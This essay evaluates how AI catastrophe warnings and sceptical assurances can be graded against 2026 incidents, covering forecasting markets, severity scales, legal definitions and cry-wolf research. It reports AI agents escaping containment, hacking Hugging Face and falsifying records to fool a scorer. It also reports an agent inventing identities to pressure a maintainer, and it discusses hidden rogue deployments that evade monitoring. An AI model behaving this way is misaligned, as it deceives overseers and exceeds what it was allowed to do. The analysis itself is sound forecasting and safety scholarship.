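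These failures are rare. Polymarket settles about 1,000 markets a month and Kalshi about 5,000. But most of those markets are about sports scores and other facts that are easy to check, so the failure rate for questions about AI catastrophe could be much higher.

On Manifold, the person who wrote a question usually resolves it, so traders can ask what the author meant. The $1 billion question's author promised not to bet on it and said that a year with only borderline events would resolve as "N/A", or perhaps as 50 percent, but that finer percentages seemed too subjective. But a clarification can change the question after people have bet. In a Manifold market on whether an AI system will kill at least 1,000 people before 2036, the author later ruled that deaths from self-driving cars could accumulate over several years.

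Sometimes the forecaster is also the judge. Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur* concerned a prediction for 2025 by the *Forbes* columnist Rob Toews, and Toews's own verdict was to settle the market. With the market at 48 percent, one trader said they would happily have bet it down to 20 percent if someone else were judging by stricter criteria, so they attributed more than half of that probability to Toews's leniency.

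Metaculus's administrators resolve its questions and annul those they can't decide, about 8 percent historically, which can bias forecasters' records.

Another proposal, from *Long list of AI questions*, is to have a "resolution council" give its best estimate of quantities such as the computing power used in the largest training run. This suits facts that companies keep secret. The council could also judge important events that no rule can define neatly, but forecasters would then have to predict its opinions, so its members should be known in advance.

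### How accurate are AI judges?

AI models can read far more than a human panel, and they have no money on the outcome. The best measurement of their accuracy is in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The study used three AI agents with internet access, all running Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to resolve 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. On the 131 questions where the three disagreed, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

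An expert forecaster then checked a random 100 of the answers and found four mistakes. One was a wrong yes and one was a wrong no. In the other two, the AI answered a question it should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 5 percent, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 9.8 percent. Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question, so a person would have needed about 325 hours for the full set.

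This is impressive, but it doesn't show that AI can settle borderline cases. AI also wrote the questions, on topics such as court cases, hurricanes and economic data. Bosse and colleagues kept only about one in nine, after other AI agents had rejected any that looked ambiguous or hard to resolve. This filter removes disputes such as whether July's attack was an "escape".

The system also missed two of the three questions, out of 100, that needed annulment. Without the tie-breaker, the Gemini agents would have annulled none of the 1,499. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini tended to trust snippets from search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source. Failing to annul is a serious weakness when grading AI warnings, because the grader will often have to say "nobody can tell".

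Some markets already give an AI even more power. In Manifold's *OpenAI (props)*, an AI adds questions about OpenAI, clarifies their rules and decides the answers, so any misunderstanding in the rules can carry over into the verdict. For incidents at AI companies, it would be safer to use models from several developers and have a person check every case where they disagree.

### A scale written five months before the attack

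A yes-or-no question loses information about partial incidents, because an attack that does $90 million of damage gets the same answer as a year with no attacks. A severity scale, which is a list of kinds of incident ranked in advance, keeps more of that information. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly published one in *AI Loss of Control Risk* in February 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

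It relies on seven warning signs, or "indicators": scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorization, pursuing a goal the designers didn't intend, and gradual drift in behavior. The levels depend on where these signs appear and how they combine. "Production" means systems in real use.

| Level | Main conditions, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs anywhere |
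| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern, and/or two or more signs in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down and corrections don't work |

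On August 6, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three sets of incidents from the summer at Level 2: the Hugging Face attack, the break-outs that Anthropic had found in its own tests, and a case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the UK case, a Claude agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

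Choosing Level 2 took a lot of judgement. All the agents were taking tests, which suggests Level 1. The think tank chose Level 2 instead because the agents acted on real systems and all three cases involved the same sign, unauthorized acquisition of resources. But it also found two signs in the OpenAI case, which is enough for Level 3, and three in the UK case, which matches part of Level 4.

The scale lists four conditions for Level 4, separated by semicolons, and doesn't make clear whether an incident must meet all of them or just one. If it must meet all four, the UK case doesn't qualify, because such incidents weren't widespread and the institute reported no evidence of harm. The case fits Level 3 better, because "and/or" suggests that two signs in one system are enough. The summary at the front of the same report leaves out this condition, so readers could reach different answers depending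 on which page they use.

New facts could raise the level further. Later in August, outside investigators described falsified command records that look like deception, which would be a third sign in the OpenAI case.

It is also unclear what the levels measure. Some conditions, such as three signs in one case, describe a single incident, while others, such as widespread incidents, describe the whole industry. An incident can be severe but rare, and one number can't express both. Grading each incident and reporting the frequency separately would solve this.

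The scale was still useful. It predates the summer, so it couldn't have been worded to make July look more or less alarming, and anyone can check the verdict against its text. A warner who said in March that 2026 would bring a Level 3 incident would now have a good argument for a hit. If the warning had been "AI will get out of control", there would be nothing definite to argue about.

### What officials mean by an incident

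Governments also need definitions, because companies may have a legal duty to report incidents. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* points out that the central term, "loss of control", appears in laws and company policies, but policymakers don't yet share an understanding of what it means in practice.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' report contains two very different definitions of loss of control. The report's own definition requires that the operator can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what the AI does. OpenAI ended the July attack by shutting down its agents, so by that definition it kept control in the end, though it had lost it for days. The report also describes a US Senate bill under which an AI that behaves contrary to human instructions can be a "loss-of-control scenario". The July attack clearly qualifies under the bill, but a chatbot that writes 200 words when a user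 asks for 100 might also qualify.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, classes an event as an incident if it has caused harm, for example to people's health, critical infrastructure, rights or property, and as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to an incident. The foreword to the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) says the definitions are meant not to be "overly prescriptive".

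The OECD uses AI to apply these labels to news stories, and the results show that the definitions leave much room for interpretation. Its monitor lists the July attack at least three times, each time as an incident but for different reasons. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) cites disruption of critical infrastructure. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) cites harm to property and disruption, and OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* cites harm to property and possibly to business operations. Anyone forecasting the number of incidents in this monitor would have to allow for one attack counting three times.

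The idea of a hazard is even broader. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) treats OpenAI's disbanding of a team that watched for catastrophic risks as a hazard because it "plausibly increases the chance of future AI incidents". If a staffing decision can be a hazard, a warning that AI hazards will increase is almost certain to come true.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act and California's 2025 Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) set higher thresholds. The table gives their definitions as legislators adopted them.

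| Term | What it requires | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Actual harm of a listed kind | Yes |
| EU "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful |
| SB 53 "catastrophic risk" | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from one incident of certain kinds | Actual harm far below this |
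| SB 53 "critical safety incident" | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or certain kinds of deception by a model | Arguable |

The July incident could count as a disruption of critical infrastructure under the OECD monitor's rules. The European law requires such a disruption to be "serious and irreversible", and Hugging Face kept operating, so a European grader would probably have to argue instead that the incident harmed property or violated people's right to data protection.

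Under California's law, the argument would be about deception, which counts if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July agents falsified records during a test meant to provoke hacking, not deceit. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could disagree about whether a scorer is part of a company's "monitoring".

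Even the theft of a model's weights would fall under the law's provision on weights only if it led to a death or an injury. On *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" took any of OpenAI's weights from the company?*, a Metaculus question written after the attack, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7 percent.

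## How do well-known AI warnings fare against the incidents of 2026?

The best-known warnings about AI catastrophe include no resolution criteria, so a grader has to work from their wording. Commentators often skip this step. On the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the July attack "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. That may be right, but a grader needs to know who predicted it, in what words, and what other people expected at the time.

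A fair grading could go like this:

1. Copy the exact words and their date. A summary written after the event is a poor substitute.
2. List the readings that a reasonable person could have taken from those words.
3. Compare each reading with the facts.
4. Ask what a rival expected when the statement was made. If the rival expected the same thing, being right is little evidence for the theory behind the statement.
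5. Give separate marks for mechanism (how the harm comes about), severity, timing and probability.

"Not due" means a claim's date hasn't arrived or its condition hasn't been met. "Cannot be graded" means the warning contains no testable claim on that point.

The warnings graded here are the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, their separate remarks on warning shots, the account of AI agents in *AI 2027*, and a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. The sceptical assurances are an argument by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; the common claim that language models have no goals; *The end is nigh*, The Spectator's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book; and Valentine's forum post *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025).

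| Statement | Mechanism | Severity | Timing | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Not due | Not due | Cannot be graded | Not due |
| Its authors on warning shots | Partly right | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded |
| *AI 2027* on agents | Mostly right | Not due | Partly right | Cannot be graded |
| Center for AI Safety statement | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded |
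| LeCun | Partly right | Right so far | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded |
| "Language models have no goals" | Wrong, if it covers agents | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded |
| The Spectator | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded | Cannot be graded |
| Valentine | Not due | Cannot be graded | Not due | Cannot be graded |

### A condition nobody has met

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) states its thesis in its title. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they co-wrote, puts the claim more carefully, saying that "the expected outcome is human extinction" if anyone builds superintelligent AI while the field's knowledge and methods are still "anything like" today's. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific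 and military ones. The July agents, which OpenAI stopped by ending their runs, fell far short of that.

The incident can't confirm the claim, and its modest harm can't refute it. The dispute over whether the book's underlying theory is falsifiable is about what the theory implies for weaker AIs. Nobody would be left to confirm the thesis itself if it came true, but it would plainly fail if somebody built a superintelligence with methods like today's and humanity survived. Defenders could still argue that the methods had improved too much to count as "anything like" the current ones.

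The probability is less clear than the title suggests. "The expected outcome" could mean anything from more likely than not to nearly certain.

The book sets no date. Bensinger and colleagues would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and they would be uncomfortable ruling it out within a year or two. The first remark would begin to look doubtful only around 2045, and no outcome could contradict the second.

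Soares has since made a more definite forecast. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. His decade without saving for retirement suggests that he has long expected something similar. But he gave these odds in October 2026, so a grader can't read them into a book from 2025 and has to treat them as a new forecast, due in October 2036.

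### What the same authors said about warning shots

*Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page on the book's website, makes some smaller claims that the events of summer 2026 bear on. Those events don't test its claim that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots", which follows from the view that humanity has essentially lost once a hostile superintelligence exists. The page also says that any disaster that could serve as a warning would almost have to come from a much weaker AI. The July attack did come from a weaker AI, but it could hardly have come from anything else, so the page earns very little credit for this claim.

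They also wrote that when AIs try a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". This held up well for a while. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) argues that people ignored nearly all of the countless potential warning shots of the previous nine months. Then the July attack made headlines and set off official investigations. The first-anniversary post by Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) includes it among the year's main events. I would count the remark as a miss because it would not have led a reader in 2025 to expect big news, though a defender could say that the July agents tried a lot harder, not a little.

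The prediction that warning shots "are unlikely to be clear" did better, since Pueyo and Higgins drew opposite conclusions from the same attack, so the mechanism was partly right. The page's answer to whether there would be warning shots at all is "Maybe", which no outcome could prove wrong.

### Agents trained to succeed

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because its claims have dates. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed a more cautious timeline to the original project, quotes several of these claims in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). According to one passage, set in late 2025, the training that teaches an AI called Agent-1 to code and browse the web will "also make it a good hacker".

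This warning was right about the cause. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, and that this skill was a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The warning was also about right on the date. In November 2025, according to Digital Spirits, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful operations.

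Those hackers, however, were people using an AI. Toner was struck that an AI had conceived, designed and carried out the July attack, which she called a first. So the most important claim is about motive.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, restated that claim on Astral Codex Ten after the attack. He argued that a model trained only to predict text will mostly imitate people. But companies want agents that finish jobs, so they also train models on tasks such as coding and hacking, which gives the models goals based on success. An agent comes to "want" to succeed at its current task, repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and gain abilities that would make it more successful in general.

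Much of this fits the July record. Agents stuck on a task broke the rules to pass it, and many kept working for days after they had the flag. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) adds that they were often eager to improve the whole group's abilities, even when this didn't help with their own task. But she also describes agents risking failure at their own tasks so that others could learn, which we wouldn't expect from agents whose main goal was to pass their own tests. The account as Alexander summarises it leaves out a motive that mattered, so its mark is "mostly right".

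The incident is also weaker evidence for the theory because the theory fits two different explanations of what the agents were doing. Alexander called the incident a "textbook-perfect example" of the theory while he still believed that the agents were trying to get an answer key. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were instead trying to fool the scorer, which fits the theory equally well.

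The scenario's record on timing is mixed. It describes these goals most fully in a later model, Agent-4, which it places in late 2027, more than a year after the real attack. In the scenario's January 2027, a safety team finds that another model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The July agents hacked into servers half a year before that date but did not copy themselves. Since the AI Futures Project found that AI progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, misbehaviour seems to have come sooner, relative to AI abilities, than the scenario projected.

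AI 2027 can't be graded on severity yet, because its scenario reaches a takeover only by 2030, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario gives no probabilities for its individual events.

The mechanism deserves much more credit as a warning given in spring 2025 than it would if given a year later. In April 2025, FutureSearch's forecasters found the scenario far-fetched. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to slow AI down, which isn't quite a prediction about motives. People who thought imitation would keep models well behaved disagreed with the mechanism more directly, and the July attack surprised them more. By April 2026, FutureSearch found it easy to imagine that somebody would catch a model pursuing independent goals by January 2027.

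FutureSearch also shows how easily a reader can find matches in a long story. It compares a passage set in May 2027, in which "AI safety sympathizers" lose influence or their jobs, with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The events have some political similarity, but a strict grader wouldn't count them as a match. FutureSearch admits it can't measure how many of the story's details were right.

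### A call for priority

The 2023 "Statement on AI Risk" says that reducing the risk of AI causing human extinction "should be a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and it gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Readers may take this to mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, or only that the risk is large enough to deserve a similar effort.

The signatories did not predict an event by any date on either reading. "Should" makes the sentence a recommendation, which can be sound even if the danger is improbable. We also can't infer from the signatures what probability the signatories had in mind. Bensinger and colleagues quote one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, as giving a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that the existential threat was more than 50 percent.

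All four marks are therefore "cannot be graded". I don't think this is a fault in a statement meant to prompt action, but the Hugging Face attack did not prove the signatories right.

### The assurances

LeCun set out his view on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several AI models to extract the arguments that Fridman's guests made. They summarise LeCun as concluding that catastrophic risks from AI are "overstated and manageable through gradual, iterative development and countermeasures". The wording is the researchers' own, so the grade should not depend on any single word of it.

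If this claim means that no AI catastrophe will ever happen, it isn't due for grading yet. If it means other people's probabilities are too high, it can't be graded without a number. The testable reading is that failures will come gradually and people will fix them as they go.

The July attack partly supports this. OpenAI stopped the runs, and attacks became far rarer when it repeated the test under the conditions of its public product. Alexander notes that Hugging Face used another company's openly available AI to work out what was happening, the sort of countermeasure LeCun had in mind. But OpenAI's first repair failed within days, and its staff had dismissed an earlier alert. The company had also had plenty of chances to learn, because models had been cheating on tests for years.

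LeCun's view gets a better mark on severity. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the attack needed an emergency response but did no major damage to Hugging Face's systems or customers. That is a manageable failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares also expected early failures to come from AIs too weak to win, so the limited harm is little evidence for LeCun's view over theirs. Koçak and colleagues find that the disagreement between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent pessimist, is partly about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people can recover from its failures. The July attack is one example of recovery, but the agents involved could not resist a shutdown.

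The assurance that language models have no goals fails at the first step of grading, because Alexander paraphrases it without giving a speaker or a date. The argument was common, but a critic of it shouldn't be the only source for its wording. We can still assess two versions of it. The events of July don't test the claim that a bare text predictor has no goals, because the agents had a great deal of further training. But those events do contradict the claim that agents built from language models won't pursue ends their makers didn't intend.

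Hundreds of agents kept working towards an unauthorised end for days. A sceptic could object to saying they had "goals", and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) calls talk of rogue agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Perhaps it is, but the argument was supposed to reassure people about behaviour, and the agents behaved this way whatever we call the cause.

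The second half of Alexander's paraphrase, that a model told to imitate a nice assistant will be nice, fared better than the first. Attacks became much rarer when OpenAI reran the test, and the ChatGPT instructions were part of what changed.

The Spectator's review appeared before the attack and calls the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and other failings. The attack does not clearly refute that phrase, which may mean only that the book's story is badly written. It would be a prediction only if it meant that AIs will never do such things, and the reviewer didn't write that. The line "The book did not convince me that the end was nigh" describes the reviewer's own state of mind. The review's boldest forecast is that Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed remedy, which includes military strikes on countries that break the rules, has a "huge chance" of starting a nuclear war. That forecast is untested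 because no government has tried the remedy.

Valentine's post, dated June 21, 2025, is the only one of these assurances that sets a date for checking it. Valentine proposes that people reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and "the situation feels basically like it does today", but admits to not knowing how to define that precisely. Valentine guesses that by then the people giving warnings will have pushed their dates back a little and will still insist that human-level AI is just around the corner.

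FutureSearch's figures let us check Valentine's prediction halfway through. During 2025, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their median dates for AI that outperforms the best human coders later, to late 2029 and early 2032 respectively, as Valentine expected. In April 2026 both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, which Valentine did not expect. After July, few people would say that things feel as they did in June 2025, but the result of a test based on feeling will depend on who is asked.

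None of these statements, on either side, contains a numerical probability. Two later statements contain numbers, but the number in the first isn't a probability.

### More than halfway to what?

On August 28, 2026, Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a complete AI takeover. Some readers understandably took this as a forecast of a takeover within six months. If AI had covered more than half the distance in six months, it would cover the rest in less than six more at the same speed. One reader listed possible routes to a takeover, including advanced nanotechnology, a robot coup and nuclear weapons, and replied that most wouldn't be available that soon.

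Cotra expanded the passage two days later. She had been comparing how the agents behaved: how many there were, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how much they deceived. She said another jump of that size could lead agents to try to maintain a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, where they would secretly keep running for their own purposes. She thought the most advanced agents would likely be *capable* of this in six months.

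A takeover would come later, if at all. The hidden agents would first have to weaken the company's monitoring and get newer models to cooperate with them. They could gain control of the company as it handed more of its work to AI. They could seize power by force only after governments and armies had come to depend on such systems.

Nothing could count against the "more than 50%" sentence, because it expresses a feeling about a distance that nobody knows how to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares had warned against this kind of arithmetic a year earlier, pointing out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

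The claim about rogue deployments is a proper forecast that comes due around the end of February 2027 and could turn out false. It would be good evidence against Cotra's forecast if outside evaluators gave the strongest agents every chance to keep a hidden process running on a copy of a company's network, and the company's ordinary monitoring caught them every time. A winter without reported incidents wouldn't be good evidence against it, because agents can have an ability without using it, and outsiders wouldn't see a successful secret deployment. Another conspicuous break-in like July's wouldn't count for much in her favour either, since the forecast is about staying hidden. The word "likely" is also vague, and could mean a probability of perhaps anywhere from 55 to 90 percent.

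The same post suggests that July might be the last clear warning we get. This is harder to test, because if no further warning comes, Cotra can say the agents have learned to hide and a sceptic can say the problem was fixed.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, quotes Cotra's final step and disagrees with it. He takes the break-outs seriously but doubts that they are precursors of AIs overthrowing governments, because military power is much harder to seize than people assume. Cotra could therefore be right about February 2027 even if Steckler is right about takeover. A finding that agents can hide inside a company would not affect his main argument. That argument would be harder to defend if agents came to control a company's AI development and the company's systems were running parts of an army.

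### A coin flip with a condition

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Field (2026) reported this in *'Sock puppets'* under a headline about a "three-year alarm bell".

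On its own, the headline's "high risk" would be as hard to score as Kent's "serious possibility". If it means 10 percent and nothing happens, the Brier score is 0.01, and if it means 50 percent, the score is 0.25. But Christiano also defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and being in control, so that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow it down, though he thinks the risk would stay "exceptionally high" even then.

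This definition has a practical advantage over extinction, because people might survive a takeover and be able to say that it had happened.

If governments or companies clearly slow AI development before November 2029, the coin-flip estimate no longer applies, leaving only "exceptionally high", which has no number. Christiano could fairly use that defence, since the condition was part of the original claim. But people could argue for years about whether particular rules had slowed development.

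If development does run at full speed and no takeover occurs by then, that will be limited evidence against Christiano's view. Three years without a takeover are about half as likely on his view (0.5) as on the view of a sceptic who gave takeover a 0.1 percent chance (0.999). An observer who had put 20 percent on Christiano's view and 80 percent on the sceptic's should then lower Christiano's share to about 11 percent.

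In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), an interview published on November 16, Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". A year without a takeover would hardly count against that forecast, since he gives that outcome a chance of about 90 percent. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. This forecast is a better early test because it requires only an invention, not a disaster. If superintelligence doesn't exist by November 2027, and the companies haven't held back, the evidence will favour a forecaster who gave superintelligence a 1 percent chance over Christiano by a factor of about 1.5.

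More break-ins like July's shouldn't count as confirmation. Christiano said that recent months had brought roughly what we might expect to see shortly before something really bad. These events would be stronger evidence if he had written down beforehand which signs he expected, and how often he would expect to see them when nothing bad followed.

His words can also be misread in the way Cotra's were. He told the audience that for most people in the room, the most likely reason they will die is an AI accident. The most likely cause of death can still have less than a 50 percent chance. If the chance of takeover were 50 percent, and 60 percent of people died in one, each person's risk would be 30 percent, which could easily exceed the risk from any single disease. In Wells's subtitle, a top researcher says that AI "will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim than any line Wells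 quotes from the opening lecture.

Christiano's critics also need to give forecasts that can be graded. Security experts interviewed in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) argue that the incidents so far call for tighter oversight rather than panic, but that is advice, not a forecast. Steckler calls the takeover scenario "unlikely", which could mean 1 percent or 30 percent. A 50 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so we can judge Christiano's only by comparing it with a numerical forecast from someone who disagreed.

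## What do vague and failed warnings cost in credibility?

If no AI takeover happens by November 2029, many people will remember Christiano's lecture as a false alarm, although he gave that outcome roughly even odds. They may then pay less attention to the next warning, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Few studies have directly measured trust in people who warn about AI. Researchers know much more about weather warnings, because false alarms are common and everyone soon learns what happened.

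### Tornadoes and icy roads

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms. They estimate that, other things being equal, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more where that share was one standard deviation higher. This is the strongest evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. But casualty figures don't show whether anyone ignored a warning, so other differences between the areas could explain part of the result.

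*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in a survey of more than 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states. On average, 87 to 88 percent of the tornado warnings in respondents' home counties had been false alarms, but respondents guessed 39 percent. Their guesses were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and that rate didn't predict whether they reported taking precautions after a tornado alert. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen next time, and 44 percent said they would be more critical.

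An earlier survey of 804 people, which Lim and colleagues review, also found that people misjudge their local false-alarm rate, but that those in counties with higher rates were less likely to act on warnings. Since people misjudged the rate, some other difference between the counties may explain the result. But Lim and colleagues relied on what people remembered doing, and nearly all their respondents lived with very high rates, so their study had little chance of detecting an effect. The cry-wolf effect on tornado warnings is probably real but modest.

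The loss of credibility can be stark in a single town. Nautilus reports that the mayor of Carnation drove to the evacuation site each time the town's emergency alarm sounded and found that "nobody's coming up".

In a laboratory, researchers can control how often alarms fail. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students managed a town's roads through 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent. A computer advised the students on whether to salt, and the researchers varied how cautious its advice was. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results for 354 participants, from which readers can calculate how many freezing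 nights each version of the advice missed.

| Computer advises salt if the chance of freezing is at least | False alarms, as a share of alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Average trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

Participants trusted the most alarmist computer least. But when they saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent did not detectably change their trust, how often they followed the advice, or the quality of their decisions, and it tripled the number of missed freezes. Telling participants the probability as well as the advice worked better. At the 20 percent threshold, it made them follow the advice more often and cut the expected cost of a night from $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for perfect decisions.

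Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found something similar with 240 students, who played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay to avoid a possible loss. Some received flat advice, some a probability, some both and some neither. When the best choice differed from the one that usually paid off, probabilities persuaded people better than flat advice did. Bolton and Katok attribute this to the false certainty of the advice, which made people lose more trust in it each time it was wrong. Giving both kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the advice was worked out did not make up for leaving out the probability.

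Most warnings about AI also ask people to depart from what they usually do, so these results are a reason to state a probability. But in earlier versions of the road experiment, LeClerc found that people who saw the probability salted less than people who saw only a temperature forecast. This happened when the chance of freezing was only about 17 to 23 percent, and salting was still worth the money. The case for precautions against AI often rests on a smaller chance of a much larger loss. Stating a 5 percent chance might protect a warner's reputation but fail to persuade the audience to act.

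### Catastrophes that missed their date

Unlike tornado forecasters, people who forecast the end of civilisation don't issue enough warnings to have a track record. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviews forecasts of climate catastrophe and points out that they are "observed only in their failure". Each forecast date that passes without a catastrophe adds a miss, while a correct forecast would leave few people to record it. This applies only to forecasts of extinction or something close to it, because survivors could record a correct forecast of famine or the loss of coastal cities.

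Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts which mention uncertainty are less visible online. Scientists mention it far more often than other forecasters do, so the public mostly sees confident forecasts by non-scientists. This is only a correlation, and confident forecasters may attract attention for other reasons. But it suggests that a whole field can lose credibility because of its least careful members, since people remember the forecasts that left no room for error when a predicted date passes. Rode and Fischbeck argue that careful scientists can add to the damage by trying to appear unanimous, which may make a catastrophe sound more serious but make the scientists harder to believe.

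### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

In December 2024, while moderating a panel of AI experts, the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, daveshap makes the same charge about the March 2023 open letter that asked AI developers for a six-month pause. He writes that the pause never happened and "nothing bad happened either".

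Defenders reply that critics rarely quote a prediction that failed. The pause letter gave no date for a disaster, and neither did the Center for AI Safety's statement two months later. When one safety advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had turned out false, nobody supplied one. This was a weak test, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the question and many of them were sympathetic, but anyone with a good example had good reason to post it.

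The search did find demands that aged badly. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict rules for a class of models that it said could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. The class included any model trained with at least 10²³ operations, and companies had already released models above that threshold. Although this was a proposal for regulation rather than a forecast, someone who hears that a class of models might threaten humanity, and then uses one every day to write emails, can reasonably trust the speaker's sense of proportion less.

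So the charge is partly right about the impression advocates gave, but mostly wrong about what they predicted. The vagueness of the warnings helps explain both. If a warning has no date, the passage of time can't prove it false, but listeners still assume a date, and many seem to have assumed that catastrophe was coming soon.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

The most popular example of a false alarm about AI is OpenAI's February 2019 announcement of GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. The company withheld the full version, and people still recall that OpenAI called it "too dangerous to release".

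The phrase "too dangerous to release" doesn't appear in OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It appeared the next day in a newspaper headline, Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019). OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications" and listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam. It didn't mention AI escaping control or killing anyone. It called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

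The headline summarized the decision fairly, since OpenAI did hold the model back because of what people might do with it. But it left out the doubts and the modest scale of the feared harm, which a grader needs to know. OpenAI was also vague, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that month to its hinting at dangers without backing them up.

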